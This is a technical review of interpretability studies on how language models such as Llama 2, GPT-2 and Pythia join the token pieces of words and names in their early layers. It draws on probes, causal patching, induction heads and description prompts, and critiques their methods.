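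The preference for longer sequences may partly explain this. A larger vocabulary tends to split words into fewer tokens, and a two-token word can rarely score above 0.40. Of the 50 best Llama 3 sequences from Wikipedia, only one has two tokens and nine have seven or more. The longest sequence in the corresponding Llama 2 list has five tokens.

The probes for Llama 3 may also be less reliable. If their training set had the same 428,000 tokens, it averaged about three examples per vocabulary entry, compared with 13 for Llama 2. Common tokens take up most of the examples, so many entries would have none.

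The researchers don't report how a random segmentation would perform, so it's unclear how low 4.4% is. By their definition of a word, almost a third of the tokens in the Wikipedia articles end a multi-token word in Llama 2, and a random procedure would match some of these by chance. Larger units may well exist in Llama 3, but finding them would require a better score and an independent list of common phrases to check the results against.

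### Is the information gone?

The probes show only that one method of reading the original tokens from the hidden state stops working. The information could still be there in another form, although the term "erasure" suggests that the model has deleted it.

Suppose that in an early layer the state at "Wars" is roughly a sum of two parts:

$$h_{\text{early}} \approx e_{\text{Wars}} + s_{\text{Star}}$$

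The first part represents the current token and the second represents "the previous token was Star". The second part would be much the same after "Star" in "Star Trek" or "Star Tribune", so a probe can learn it from those examples and use it for *Star Wars*. Now suppose that a few layers later the model has replaced the sum with one vector for the film:

$$h_{\text{later}} \approx v_{\text{Star Wars}}$$

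This vector still determines both tokens, because only one film has that name. But a probe can learn to connect it to "Star" only if *Star Wars* appeared in the probe's training text, and the median test sequence never appeared there. This rules out an imbalance in the training text, but it also means that the probes mostly had no chance to learn codes for particular names. Llama 2 had many chances to learn them, because it trained on two trillion tokens.

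On this account, the fading information is a general code for "the previous token", which works the same way for any sequence. Researchers could test for a code specific to each name by training probes on many sentences that contain the same names and testing them on new sentences. If the probes could recover "Star" at layer 9, the information would still be there.

The repetition prompt already provides evidence of this kind for ordinary words. Kaplan and colleagues had Llama 2 7B write out split words from a single hidden state, which would be impossible if that state no longer determined the tokens. However, their best results came from layers 5 to 7, earlier than the layer 9 used for the erasure score, so some of the general code could still have been present. Running both tests on the same words at each layer would settle this.

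When a word also exists as a single token, the probe may fail because the model has successfully joined the pieces. Busigin and Pinter found that after "fo" and "lder", the hidden state comes to resemble the one for the intact token "folder". A probe for the current token should then stop outputting "lder" and might well output "folder" instead, which the researchers would score as an error.

A third possibility, between deletion and re-encoding, is that the hidden state may only identify the word, with the model's weights supplying the spelling when needed. Some evidence suggests that models do this with the letters inside a token. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that token embeddings don't fully encode a token's letters, especially those after the first. Models improve at spelling in their intermediate layers, and in three of the four models tested, this happened at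 the layer that attended most to the token being spelled.

If whole words work the same way, a successful repetition doesn't prove that the tokens were stored in the vector. The tokens still wouldn't be lost, since the vector and the weights together are enough to recover them.

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, looked for information about letters in 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They placed words in a neutral sentence of the form 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence' and trained probes on the word's own tokens. In every model, the probes identified the first and last letters better than a guess based on the word's length and its unordered set of letters.

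This result is compatible with erasure. About 70% of the extra accuracy was already present in the embeddings, before any layer had run. Each probe's reported accuracy is also from its best layer, which may come before the layers where the tokens fade.

Another result from the same study fits the idea of spelling on demand. When the prompt asked for the word's last letter, a second signal appeared at the answer position in later layers, and it was stronger in larger models. The probe at the answer position was less accurate than the one at the word itself in Qwen3 0.6B (0.257 above the baseline, compared with 0.307), but more accurate in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 (0.434, compared with 0.344). Acharya and colleagues leave open whether the larger models compute the letter there or only put it into a form that is easier to probe. The answer position also has access to all the word's tokens,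 so the letter need not have come from the last token.

### Separate routes for wording and meaning

In ordinary text, too, later positions can still attend to "Star" even if the state at "Wars" keeps no information about it. A model could therefore use the last token for the meaning and the individual tokens for the exact wording.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found attention heads that divide the work this way. (An attention block has many heads, each with its own weights.) They studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, open models from 2023 and 2024.

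Researchers already knew of induction heads, which help a model repeat an earlier passage by finding the token that came next the first time. Feucht and colleagues call these token induction heads and describe a second type, concept induction heads, which copy a whole word at once.

To find the second type, they wrote prompts in which random tokens come before a word such as "waxwing", which is split into w, ax and wing. The same random tokens then repeat, followed by "w". In a second version, other random tokens replace the whole first half, so there is no "waxwing" to copy.

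They ran both versions and copied the output of one head from the first run into the second, at the last random token before the final "w". They then measured how much this raised the probability of "ax" one position later:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{ax} \mid \text{patched}) - P(\text{ax} \mid \text{unpatched})$$

At the patched position, the next token to write is "w". A head that copied only one token would help with "w" but not with "ax", so a head with a high score must have brought in more of the word. The researchers averaged the score over 1,024 names from CounterFact. When they used random tokens instead of names, the largest effect was at most a third as large in every model, so these heads don't simply copy any two tokens in a row.

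The two types of head attend to different positions. When Llama 2 is about to copy "windowpane" (window, p, ane), its token heads attend to "window", the token it will write next, while its concept heads attend to "ane", the last token of the word. In the erasure experiments, traces of the other tokens faded at this last position.

The researchers then switched off the highest-scoring heads of each type by replacing their outputs with an average, and gave the models lists of ten words to copy or translate. In Llama 2, switching off concept heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at verbatim copying. Switching off token heads ruined its ability to copy nonsense tokens but left translation intact. The model could still copy English words after either intervention. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 behaved similarly, but the effect of removing token heads was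 less clear in Pythia.

The result for English words bears directly on erasure. With its main token heads switched off, Llama 2 could still start writing the right word, presumably using what the concept heads took from the ends of words. This evidence comes from the model's normal operation, whereas repetition requires inserting a middle-layer state into another prompt. However, the test checked only the first token of each word, and some concept heads also attend slightly to other positions.

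When the researchers asked the altered models to copy whole sentences, the models began to paraphrase. With 32 token heads switched off, Llama 2 changed "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines", and "in many cases" into "many times". Llama 3 rewrote a short Python loop in a more compact, equivalent form.

Feucht and colleagues compare this with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow a brain injury. One patient read the word CANARY as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school". He could still recover roughly what a word meant, but not its letters.

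The information the concept heads carry also seems largely independent of language. The researchers took the outputs of 80 of these heads while Llama 2 was translating a word from Spanish into Italian, and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then tended to write the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. These outputs can hardly consist of the original tokens, yet the model can produce a correct spelling from them once the language is clear.

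Meaning alone can't always determine the spelling, because "sofa" and "couch" mean nearly the same thing. A model that repeats the right one of the two from a single hidden state must have something more specific to go on. In their later study of vector arithmetic in Llama 2 7B, Feucht and colleagues found that last-token states do contain information about written form. They built a "token lens" by adding up the matrices with which the 80 strongest token heads transform a hidden state:

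$$L_{\text{token}} = \sum_{(\ell,j)} O_{\ell j} V_{\ell j}$$

Here the weights $V_{\ell j}$ determine what head $j$ in layer $\ell$ takes from a hidden state, and the weights $O_{\ell j}$ determine what it writes to the residual stream. A "concept lens" uses the concept heads in the same way.

Turning a singular noun into a plural worked through either lens, since it changes both the meaning and the spelling. Adding an "s" to a verb worked only through the token lens. The lenses also stayed as accurate when reduced from 4,096 dimensions to 256. So the written form may occupy a fairly small part of the hidden state, separate from the part that holds the meaning.

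The arithmetic was an easier test than the erasure probes' because the lens only had to find the nearest word among those in the task, while a probe had to choose from the whole vocabulary. The researchers also picked the best layer for each task and didn't separate single-token words from split ones. Applying the token lens at the last token of split words, from layer 9 upwards, would show more directly whether information about the earlier tokens remains there in a form that the model's own heads can read.

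## Which components join the pieces, and in which layers?

Studies of open models released between 2019 and 2024 mostly agree that attention brings the pieces of a word together at its last token, where the MLPs turn them into something like the whole word. The studies disagree about how the MLPs do this, and the number of layers involved varies widely between models.

### Neurons that respond to pairs of tokens

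An MLP block consists of many neurons. Each one compares the hidden state $h$ with its own set of weights $w_k$, and if the match is strong enough, it adds a fixed vector $v_k$ to the residual stream. Leaving out details that vary between models, the output of the block is

$$m(h) = \sum_k f(w_k \cdot h + b_k)\, v_k$$

where $f$ turns negative numbers into roughly zero and $b_k$ is a constant called the bias.

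A negative bias lets a neuron detect a pair of words. Suppose the token "security" contributes 3 to $w_k \cdot h$, information about "social" brought in by attention contributes another 3, and the bias is −5. The neuron stays off when only one word is present, because the total is −2, but fires when both are present and the total is 1.

Elhage and colleagues noticed neurons of this kind in 2022, such as one that fired on "ing" after "Trend". Gurnee and colleagues searched for them systematically in Pythia models from 2023. They chose 21 compounds whose words mean something different separately, including "social security" and "prime factors", and looked for neurons that fired on the second word only when it followed the first.

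Many neurons seemed to detect one compound almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors", yet most of its 20 strongest responses in 10 billion tokens of text were to German words beginning with "Schönhe".

Later layers therefore can't determine which phrase is present from one neuron's activation, but they can from the activations of several neurons together. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 2 for "social security" and as much as 3 for some other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of them. Their activations add up to 6 for "social security" and at most 3 for anything else. Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons in one layer whose summed activations separated "social security" almost completely from all other token combinations in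 their data.

This way of sharing neurons, called superposition, lets a layer recognize far more phrases than it has neurons. It suits phrases well because only one two-token sequence can end at any given position, so the layer never has to represent two at once. Gurnee and colleagues worked out that neurons doing this should have large input weights and strongly negative biases, as in the "social security" example. They found that combination mainly in the first quarter of the layers.

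In Pythia, such neurons can appear no earlier than the second layer. Attention and the MLP run in parallel within each layer, so the first MLP receives information only about the current token. The evidence shows only what these neurons respond to. Researchers have to change or remove the neurons' outputs to learn whether the model depends on them.

### Where the last token attends

Kaplan and colleagues propose that attention first gathers the earlier pieces of a word at its last token, and that the MLPs then retrieve the whole word from an internal lexicon.

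To examine the first stage, they took 5,571 words that the Llama 2 tokenizer splits in two and measured how strongly the second piece attended to the first in each layer of Llama 2 7B. Attention in early layers is concentrated on nearby tokens in any text, so as a baseline they also measured how strongly single-token words attended to the token before them.

Split words and single-token words both attended strongly to the previous token in the first two or three layers, and split words did so significantly more in layers 1 and 2 (counting from zero). The split words' attention to the earlier piece then fell by up to about 90%, and from layer 3 to layer 17 it was lower than single-token words' attention to the previous token. Words of three and four tokens showed a similar pattern. The model seems to collect the pieces early and then make little further use of their positions.

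Attention weights show where a head takes information from, but not whether that information matters. To test whether it does, Yang and colleagues blocked attention between letters of the same word in three instruction-tuned models from 2024 while the models read text split into single characters. Blocking it in the first five layers lowered the share of words that the models rebuilt internally. Blocking it from the early layers on also substantially lowered accuracy on question-answering tests.

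### How a head finds the right piece

*Sapiens* is two tokens in GPT-2, "_sap" and "iens". An attention head at "iens" has to attend more to "_sap" than to hundreds of other tokens that may come before it. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, showed that much of this difference in attention can be calculated from the weights of the first attention layer, without running the model on any text.

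They studied the smallest GPT-2, a 12-layer model from 2019. It adds a learned vector for the position, $p$, to the embedding of each token, $e$. Leaving out the rescaling, a head at position $i$ gives an earlier position $j$ the score

$$s_{ij} = (e_i + p_i)\, W (e_j + p_j)^\top + b\,(e_j + p_j)^\top$$

where the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ come from the head's weights. Multiplying this out gives six terms, and the researchers examined them separately.

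The term $e_i W e_j^\top$ depends only on the two tokens. In two heads, "_sap" had the highest score for "iens" out of all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In one of them, head 7, the second-highest was "Al", which forms "Aliens". The same weights in head 7 also link the parts of names. For "_Jackson", the highest-scoring tokens were "_Peter", "_Jesse" and "_Michael".

Kamoda and colleagues then checked how well each head's scores matched the token pairs that occur in a large collection of web text. They used AUROC, a measure that is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one. Head 7 averaged 0.88, and two others were at about 0.8. Four of the twelve heads were below 0.5. One of these, head 1, gives the highest scores to copies of the current token, which doesn't help join different pieces.

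Two of the terms that involve position favour nearby tokens. One rises steadily towards the current position, and the other rises and falls in waves. When the researchers added the two terms and converted the scores into attention weights, almost all the weight fell on the closest tokens. So a head at "iens" gives higher scores to "_sap" and to nearby tokens, and the two effects add up when the word is *sapiens*. On real text, head 7 concentrated on nearby tokens, much as predicted from the weights.

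A preference for close tokens isn't useful when a word is already complete. Kamoda and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't explain how the model turns the mechanism off in such cases. Kaplan and colleagues' comparison suggests that Llama 2 at least weakens it, since single-token words attended less to the previous token in layers 1 and 2.

### MLP outputs that already name the word

For the second stage, Kaplan and colleagues went back to their misspelled words, such as "develpoment". They applied the same lens, which looks for the closest input embedding, to the output of each MLP block instead of the full hidden state. The correctly spelled word appeared in the MLP outputs a few layers before the hidden state. Over all layers, at least one MLP output matched the word in 70% of cases, compared with 66% for the hidden state.

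(The introduction to the paper gives 85% for the share of words that show up in an MLP output. The experiment itself supports only the 70%. In the main text, 85% is the result of a different measurement, the retrieval rate from the hidden state in the next experiment, before the researchers removed anything.)

They next split single-token words ending in "ing", "ion" or "est" before the ending, as in "eat" and "ing". They used the lens to find MLP outputs at the ending that matched the whole word, and set those outputs to zero. This affected about 5% of the layers, or one or two per word in a 32-layer model. The share of words that the lens could retrieve from the hidden state fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of MLP outputs at random had almost no effect.

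Much of this drop could follow from the arithmetic alone. The researchers used the lens to choose vectors that point towards the word, removed them from the hidden state, and then used the same lens to check whether the state still pointed towards the word.

A second test avoids the circularity by looking at what the model writes. The researchers split the names of countries into two tokens and asked for their capitals:

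| Condition | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Country name intact | 95% |
| Country name split | 88% |
| Split, random MLP outputs removed | 74% |
| Split, MLP outputs that name the country removed | 41% |

Random removals lowered the score by 14 points and targeted ones by 47, so the outputs that name the country matter for the answer. It's less clear that they matter because they complete the name. MLPs at the end of a name also add facts about what it refers to, as Geva and colleagues found in GPT-2. An output that points towards "France" may also carry information about Paris, and removing it would remove both. The random removals were also not necessarily in the same layers as the targeted ones. A stricter control would remove an equally large part of the output from the same blocks, but in a direction unrelated to the country.

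### Pairs of splits that share a token

Busigin and Pinter designed an experiment that separates the two kinds of block more cleanly. Working mainly on Llama 2 7B, they split single-token words in two and measured success by canonicity, the similarity between the hidden states of the split and intact words at layer 30 of 32. They chose layer 30 because similarity there tracks the model's next-token predictions most closely. The last layer is less useful because it reshapes the hidden state to predict the next token.

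They then put together pairs of splits that have one token in common, where one split succeeds and the other fails:

| Shared token | Successful split | Canonicity | Failed split | Canonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | po, or | 0.91 | err, or | 0.48 |
| First | fo, lder | 0.94 | fo, od | 0.51 |

The comparison used over 6,000 pairs that share a last token and over 6,000 that share a first token, all with a difference in canonicity of at least 0.30. When the last token is the same, everything at its position starts out the same, so any difference in the outcome must come from the first token through attention. When the first token is the same, attention can collect only the same information from it, so the difference must arise from how the model processes the last token.

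The experiment uses causal patching, which means copying the output of one component from one run into another to see what it causes. The researchers copied an output from the successful run into the failed one at the last token and let the model finish. If an output from "po, or" makes the "err, or" run end up with a state like the one for "poor", that output must have carried information that makes the difference. They report how much of the distance between the two runs the copy covers:

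$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

Here each $c$ is the similarity to the intact word from the successful run, "poor" in this example. On average, copying the attention output of layer 1 raised the similarity from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 in the successful run. This closed 0.25 of the 0.47 gap, or 53%.

For pairs with the same last token, copying the attention output from layer 1 had the largest effect of any single component in any layer. Copying outputs from layer 0 had no effect, and later attention blocks added little. The MLPs contributed less, with a peak of 28% at layer 2. Layer 1, the second layer because numbering starts from zero, is also one of the two layers where Kaplan and colleagues saw split words attend unusually strongly to their earlier pieces.

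When the two runs had the same first token, the result reversed. Layer 1's attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while its MLP output closed 53%. The attention outputs were already nearly identical in the two runs (average cosine similarity 0.95), so there was little to transfer.

The useful part of the layer 1 MLP's output seems to depend on information that attention has brought in by then. The 53% alone doesn't show this, because the MLP's output would differ between "lder" and "od" even if it did not use "fo", so copying it might only convey that the last token was "lder". But the layer 0 MLP also receives the two different tokens, and copying its output had no comparable effect.

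Both interventions also changed what the model wrote. Before patching, failed splits with a shared last token led to the same top prediction as the intact word 3.5% of the time. Copying the layer 1 attention output raised this to 27.6%. Copying it from an unrelated word gave 3.9%, and the rate for fully successful splits was 60.4%. The results for the MLP were similar.

Busigin and Pinter repeated the attention experiment on ordinary two-word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat", to check whether the effect occurs with any two tokens. On a measure that works for both kinds of text, the copy closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary sequences and 50.8% for split words. However, the meaning of "cat" hardly depends on the article before it. Pairs such as "social security" and "airport security" would be a harder comparison and show whether the same layer joins words into phrases.

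These results make layer 1 the most important single layer in Llama 2 7B, but other layers also matter. Copying the entire hidden state at the last token closed about 60% of the gap after layer 1 and more than 80% after layer 2. Kaplan and colleagues could match the hidden states of split words to the intact word with high accuracy only from around layer 8. The state can therefore contain most of what determines the outcome several layers before it resembles the word's own embedding closely enough for the lens to decode.

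### Three heads and a small nudge

Each layer of Llama 2 7B has 32 attention heads. In layer 1, copying head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap between splits with the same last token, and copying heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Copying all three at once closed 39%, more than the two results combined. The other heads contributed little.

The effect came from the content that these heads read from the first token. Copying only the attention pattern, or the queries and keys that determine it, made almost no difference. The heads presumably attend to the first piece in both "po, or" and "err, or", but read different content from it. So the kind of matching that Kamoda and colleagues found in GPT-2 may be necessary for joining a word, but it doesn't seem to determine which splits succeed in Llama 2.

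The three heads don't output the finished word. The cosine similarity between their outputs and the embedding of the intact word averaged only 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about ±0.016, so 0.053 is small but probably not due to chance. The similarity between the heads' outputs and the word also predicted canonicity moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.52.

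The MLP then has to turn this weak signal and the local token into something close to the word. In successful splits, zeroing the layer 1 MLP output at the last token lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest drop from any single MLP. Zeroing the layer 0 MLP output caused a drop nearly as large, while removing any single MLP after layer 3 had little effect.

### Longer words and relays

Words split into more pieces take more layers to join. Busigin and Pinter split single-token words into up to six pieces and compared pairs that differ only in the first piece, such as "ant, ic, ipa, tion" and "part, ic, ipa, tion". They copied the hidden state at the last token after each layer and found the first layer where this closed 80% of the gap. In Llama 2 7B, that was layer 2 for two pieces, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six.

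The model needs about three more layers to join a third piece, and less than one more for each later piece. A piece's distance from the last one also matters. When three-piece words differed only in the middle piece, which is next to the last one, the model reached 80% at layer 3 instead of layer 5. Information from nearby pieces arrives first, which fits the order in which words are added to descriptions of names.

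The architecture doesn't require this delay. It arises partly because the pieces in between pass information along. Busigin and Pinter showed this by reversing the direction of patching. In a successful run, they replaced the hidden state at an intermediate piece with the one from the failed run. The token at that position is the same in both words, so any harm to the final result must come from replacing information about the first piece that this position had collected and would have passed on.

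In five-piece words, each intermediate position mattered for two or three layers, and this window moved about one layer deeper with each position to the right. Replacing all the intermediate positions at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. For five-piece words, the combined drop was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing each position separately, so the other positions can partly compensate when one is replaced.

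The 21% drop also left most of the result intact. Either the last token gets much of its information about the first piece directly, or the relays recover from a disturbance in one layer because they can read the first piece again. Blocking attention from the last token to the first piece in every layer would help distinguish these explanations.

### Twelve models and three ways to encode position

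Busigin and Pinter tested both stages in twelve models released between 2019 and 2024. In every model, attention brought in the information from the first piece, and the MLPs that mattered most were in the same layers or just after them. The number of layers varied greatly between models. The table shows the first layer where copying the hidden state at the last token closed at least 80% of the gap.

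| Position encoding | Model | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces | Layers in model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | GPT-J 6B | 1 | 2 | 5 | 28 |
| RoPE | Llama 2 7B | 2 | 5 | 5 | 32 |
| RoPE | Gemma 2 2B | 2 | 4 | 5 | 26 |
| RoPE | Pythia 410M | 3 | 5 | 6 | 24 |
| RoPE | Pythia 1B | 3 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| RoPE | Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 5 | 6 | 32 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM 7B | 5 | 10 | 17 | 30 |
| Learned | GPT-Neo 1.3B | 5 | 8 | 11 | 24 |
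| Learned | OPT 1.3B | 7 | 10 | 11 | 24 |
| Learned | GPT-2 Large | 7 | 13 | 15 | 36 |
| Learned | GPT-2 XL | 7 | 14 | 17 | 48 |
| Learned | OPT 6.7B | 10 | 13 | 14 | 32 |

The models differ in how they represent the order of tokens. Those with learned positions, like GPT-2, add a different vector at each position. RoPE rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, so that the attention score reflects the distance between two tokens. ALiBi lowers the attention score more the farther apart the tokens are.

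In Busigin and Pinter's summary, models with RoPE need 1 to 5 layers and models with learned positions need 5 to 10. Size and depth don't explain the difference. The three Pythia models range from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters but need the same number of layers. GPT-J and GPT-Neo share a tokenizer and were trained on the same text, but GPT-J needs far fewer layers.

Their untested explanation is that a RoPE head can pick out the previous token precisely in one step, while a model with learned positions first has to compute from two absolute positions which token comes just before. Kamoda and colleagues' analysis makes this less certain. In the smallest GPT-2, heads in the first layer already favour close tokens, using only the learned positions, and they also favour tokens that belong together. Yet copying the hidden state after layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap in both GPT-2 models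 in the table. Either favouring close tokens is not precise enough, or finding the right piece isn't what takes these models so long.

The evidence that position encoding is the cause is also weaker than one would expect from twelve models. The five models with learned positions come from three families and all use the GPT-2 tokenizer. GPT-J is the only model that combines that tokenizer with RoPE. BLOOM is the only ALiBi model, and with four pieces it is as slow as GPT-2 XL. Training two models that differ only in position encoding would settle whether it is the cause.

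Whatever causes the differences in the table, layer numbers from one model can't be assumed to hold for another. Causal tracing by Meng and colleagues pointed to an early site at layer 15 of GPT-2 XL. That model needs 14 layers to join three pieces and 17 to join four, so part of what they observed there may have been the model still joining the pieces of the subject's name.

### Does the MLP retrieve words or compose them?

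Kaplan and colleagues describe the second stage as retrieval, in which the MLPs store words in their weights and add the stored word to the residual stream when the right pieces come together. Busigin and Pinter describe it as continuous composition, in which the MLP smoothly transforms the two inputs into a new vector instead of looking up a stored word.

Their main evidence is that canonicity changes smoothly when they scale the layer 1 MLP output, but scaling a stored vector would have the same effect. The result with the output turned off may be more informative, because canonicity was still 0.78, much closer to a successful split than to a failed one like "err, or". So if the model retrieves the word, the layer 1 MLP can't hold the only copy.

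The retrieval account allows for that, because a "soft" lexicon can hold the same word in several layers. Storing words in an MLP also doesn't imply all-or-nothing retrieval. In the formula for $m(h)$, the output is a sum of stored vectors $v_k$, each weighted by how well the input matches $w_k$. A slightly different input gives slightly different weights, so an MLP that stores words would also respond smoothly over most of its range.

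The two accounts' predictions differ more clearly when the input changes. Researchers could blend the attention outputs from "po, or" and "err, or" in different proportions and feed the mixture into the MLP. If the MLP holds separate entries for "poor" and "error", its output should stay near one word and then switch fairly quickly to the other as the proportions change. If it composes the words, its output should move gradually from one to the other. The neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found make a mixed result likely, because each has a threshold, but the sum of many neurons with different thresholds can look smooth.

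The answer may also depend on the model. Peng and colleagues found the same contrast between Gemma 2 and Llama 3 in versions without instruction training, so it seems to come from pretraining. Even in Llama 3, though, a simple classifier could use the summed vectors of two separately processed pieces to detect whether a word had meaningful parts. Its F1 score was above 80%, compared with about 56% for guessing. The pieces evidently carry some usable information about the word before the model processes them together, but this result doesn't show how the MLPs use it.

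### Names

Busigin and Pinter's method can't test names like "Space Needle" or "Pietro Mennea", which have no single-token form to compare with. All the results on heads, relays and position encoding therefore come from common words in splits that the tokenizer would never produce. A low score means only that the split word's state differs from the intact word's, so the model might still handle the split word well in some other form.

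Less direct evidence suggests that models assemble names in a similar way. Kaplan and colleagues measured attention on words that the tokenizer actually splits. Kamoda and colleagues found that the same head links "_sap" with "iens" and "_Peter" with "_Jackson". When Geva and colleagues switched off early MLPs at the end of a subject's name in GPT-2, much of the information the model had gathered about the subject disappeared.

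Names could still differ from a word like "folder", which the model often processes as a single token during training. Joining "fo" and "lder" leads back to a state the model already uses. It has no such state for "Pietro Mennea", so the MLPs may need more layers to build one. Researchers could apply the same design to names by comparing pairs that share a first name or surname, such as "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Jackson", and using a description or repetition prompt in place of canonicity.

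### Predicting a failed join

Because the early layers largely settle the outcome, a probe should be able to tell in advance whether a split word will end up close to its intact form. Busigin and Pinter took the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, averaged the early hidden states of each group, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction:

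$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}} \rVert}$$

The further a new hidden state lies along $d$, the more likely the join is to succeed. At layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, position along $d$ predicted success with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. Shuffling the labels reduced accuracy to chance. A direction fitted to isolated words also predicted success for different words in sentences, with an AUROC of 0.91. Across the twelve models, AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

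Leaving out the middle 60% of splits makes the task easier than in practice, where most cases are not extreme. Busigin and Pinter suggest using such a probe to flag words that a model has failed to assemble, before the model writes an answer. In ordinary text, those would mostly be words that the tokenizer always splits, and nobody has yet checked whether the same direction predicts anything for them. A simple first test would be to compare its scores with the results of a repetition prompt on the same words.

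## Does the hidden state hold the whole name, or does the model fill it in?

We can use a repetition or description prompt to check other methods only if we know what its output means. When a model describes Diana after receiving a vector from layer 6, the vector might already have encoded whom the name refers to. But it might also have contained only part of the name, or all the parts without combining them, and the model might have supplied the rest as it wrote.

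### From a description to a resolved name

For a hidden state from layer $\ell$ and an entity E, the argument needs four premises:

1. After receiving the state, the model writes a description that fits E.
2. It would not have written that description without the state.
3. The state contains enough of the name to single out E, so the model isn't guessing from one part of it.
4. The state already represents E as one thing, so the remaining layers only have to put it into words.

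If all four hold, the model had resolved the name by layer $\ell$. A description prompt directly tests only the first.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the insertion can add information. They claim only that the method shows what a model can decode from the state with the help of those layers. This claim is sound, but it doesn't establish premises 3 and 4.

The last premise could fail if the state at "Smith" after layer 3 contains separate records of "Will" and "Smith". Layers 4 and up could then join the two into a representation of the actor during the target run, and the description would look the same as if the source run had already joined them. Researchers could test for this by switching off the next few MLPs at the position of the inserted state, since early MLPs seem to do much of the joining. If the state already represents the actor, this should harm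 the description no more than it does for a one-token name like "France".

This gap matters less if the question is only whether the last token has what the model needs to identify the person. When researchers insert a state into the same model at the layer it came from, the same layers process it next as in the source run. If those layers can get from the state to the actor in one run, they probably can in the other. So a correct description is reasonable evidence that the last token has enough information, even if it doesn't show when the model joins the parts of the name.

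### Diana and Alexander

Premise 3 is in more doubt for some names than for others, as two of the published traces illustrate. (What follows is an analysis of those traces, not an experiment.)

Many women have been Princess of Wales, but web training text contains far more about Diana than about the others. The model might therefore have written about her even if the state at layer 6 contained only "Princess of Wales". The layer 5 description is some evidence against this, because it covers any wife of a Prince of Wales and doesn't mention Diana, even though the model had a similar state. The change at layer 6 could have come from the first word of the name being added to the state, or from an early MLP adding facts about the best-known holder of the title.

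"Alexander the Great" is a better test. From the ending, Pythia 12B produced Great Britain, the Wall Street crash and Wall Street, so it did not fill in Alexander by default from the words "the Great". The simplest explanation for Alexander's appearance at layer 5 is that information from the first word had reached the ending by then.

We can express the difference as a likelihood ratio:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{E described} \mid \text{the state has the whole name})}{P(\text{E described} \mid \text{the state has only the ending})}$$

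As an invented example, suppose a model describes the right person 95% of the time when it has the whole name. If it describes Diana 60% of the time from "Princess of Wales" alone, the ratio is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, so a description of Diana is weak evidence that it has the whole name. If it describes Alexander 5% of the time from "the Great" alone, the ratio is 19, and a description of him is much stronger evidence.

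By this standard, "Dwayne Johnson" is fairly strong evidence because many Johnsons are well known. "Queen Victoria" and "George Washington" are weaker, since "Victoria" alone can bring up the queen and "Washington" alone the president. Even "Alexander the Great" is not conclusive, because once the state at "Great" represents a ruler's epithet and not just an adjective, the model may guess Alexander before Catherine, Peter or Frederick.

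### Comparisons that would expose a guess

If the model always writes its most likely next token, the description depends only on the target prompt $T$ and the inserted state $h$. Write it as $G(h, T)$. For source prompts A and B,

$$G(h_A, T) \neq G(h_B, T) \;\Rightarrow\; h_A \neq h_B$$

If two names differ only in their first word, any difference between their descriptions must come from that word. The table shows this comparison for Diana, along with three other controls.

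| Control | Source prompt | Sign that the model was guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Same ending, other person | Alexandra, Princess of Wales | It describes Diana |
| Invented name | Orlena, Princess of Wales | It describes Diana |
| Ending alone | Princess of Wales, or just Wales | Diana appears at about the same layer |
| Unrelated vector | A word from a text about farming | It describes a princess |

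Each description has to fit its own name. If the state for Alexandra led to a description of Cardiff, we would know that it differed from Diana's state, but not that it contained "Alexandra". When we test the last word without the rest of the name, we also need to put some neutral text before it, because models often have unusual hidden states at the first token of a text.

The unrelated vector tests premise 2. It would reveal descriptions that come from the target prompt, such as "American actor" copied from the entry for Leonardo DiCaprio. The other three controls test premise 3.

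Results for an invented name are harder to interpret. If the model describes Diana for "Orlena, Princess of Wales", the word "Orlena" may not have reached the last token, or it may have reached it without changing the description because Diana was so much more likely.

### When expectation overrides the inserted state

Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-Patchscopes*, found signs of the same problem with colours. They gave a model a source prompt such as "Here is a purple broccoli", took the hidden states at "broccoli", and inserted them into a question asking whether the colour of x is green or purple. The answer was often "green". They asked every question with the options in both orders, so a preference for the first option can't explain the result.

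The experiment covered four open chat models from 2023 to 2025, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models named the colour from the source text less often for objects where they had a clear preference between the two colours than for other objects. The drop ranged from 11.8% to 28.5% and averaged 18.8%.

The gap doesn't show where the colour was lost. The source run may have recorded an unexpected colour more weakly at "broccoli", in which case the description would be partly right about the state. Still, the result suggests that the model's expectations can lead it to complete a name that the state contains only in part, or to miss a less famous person whom the state identifies.

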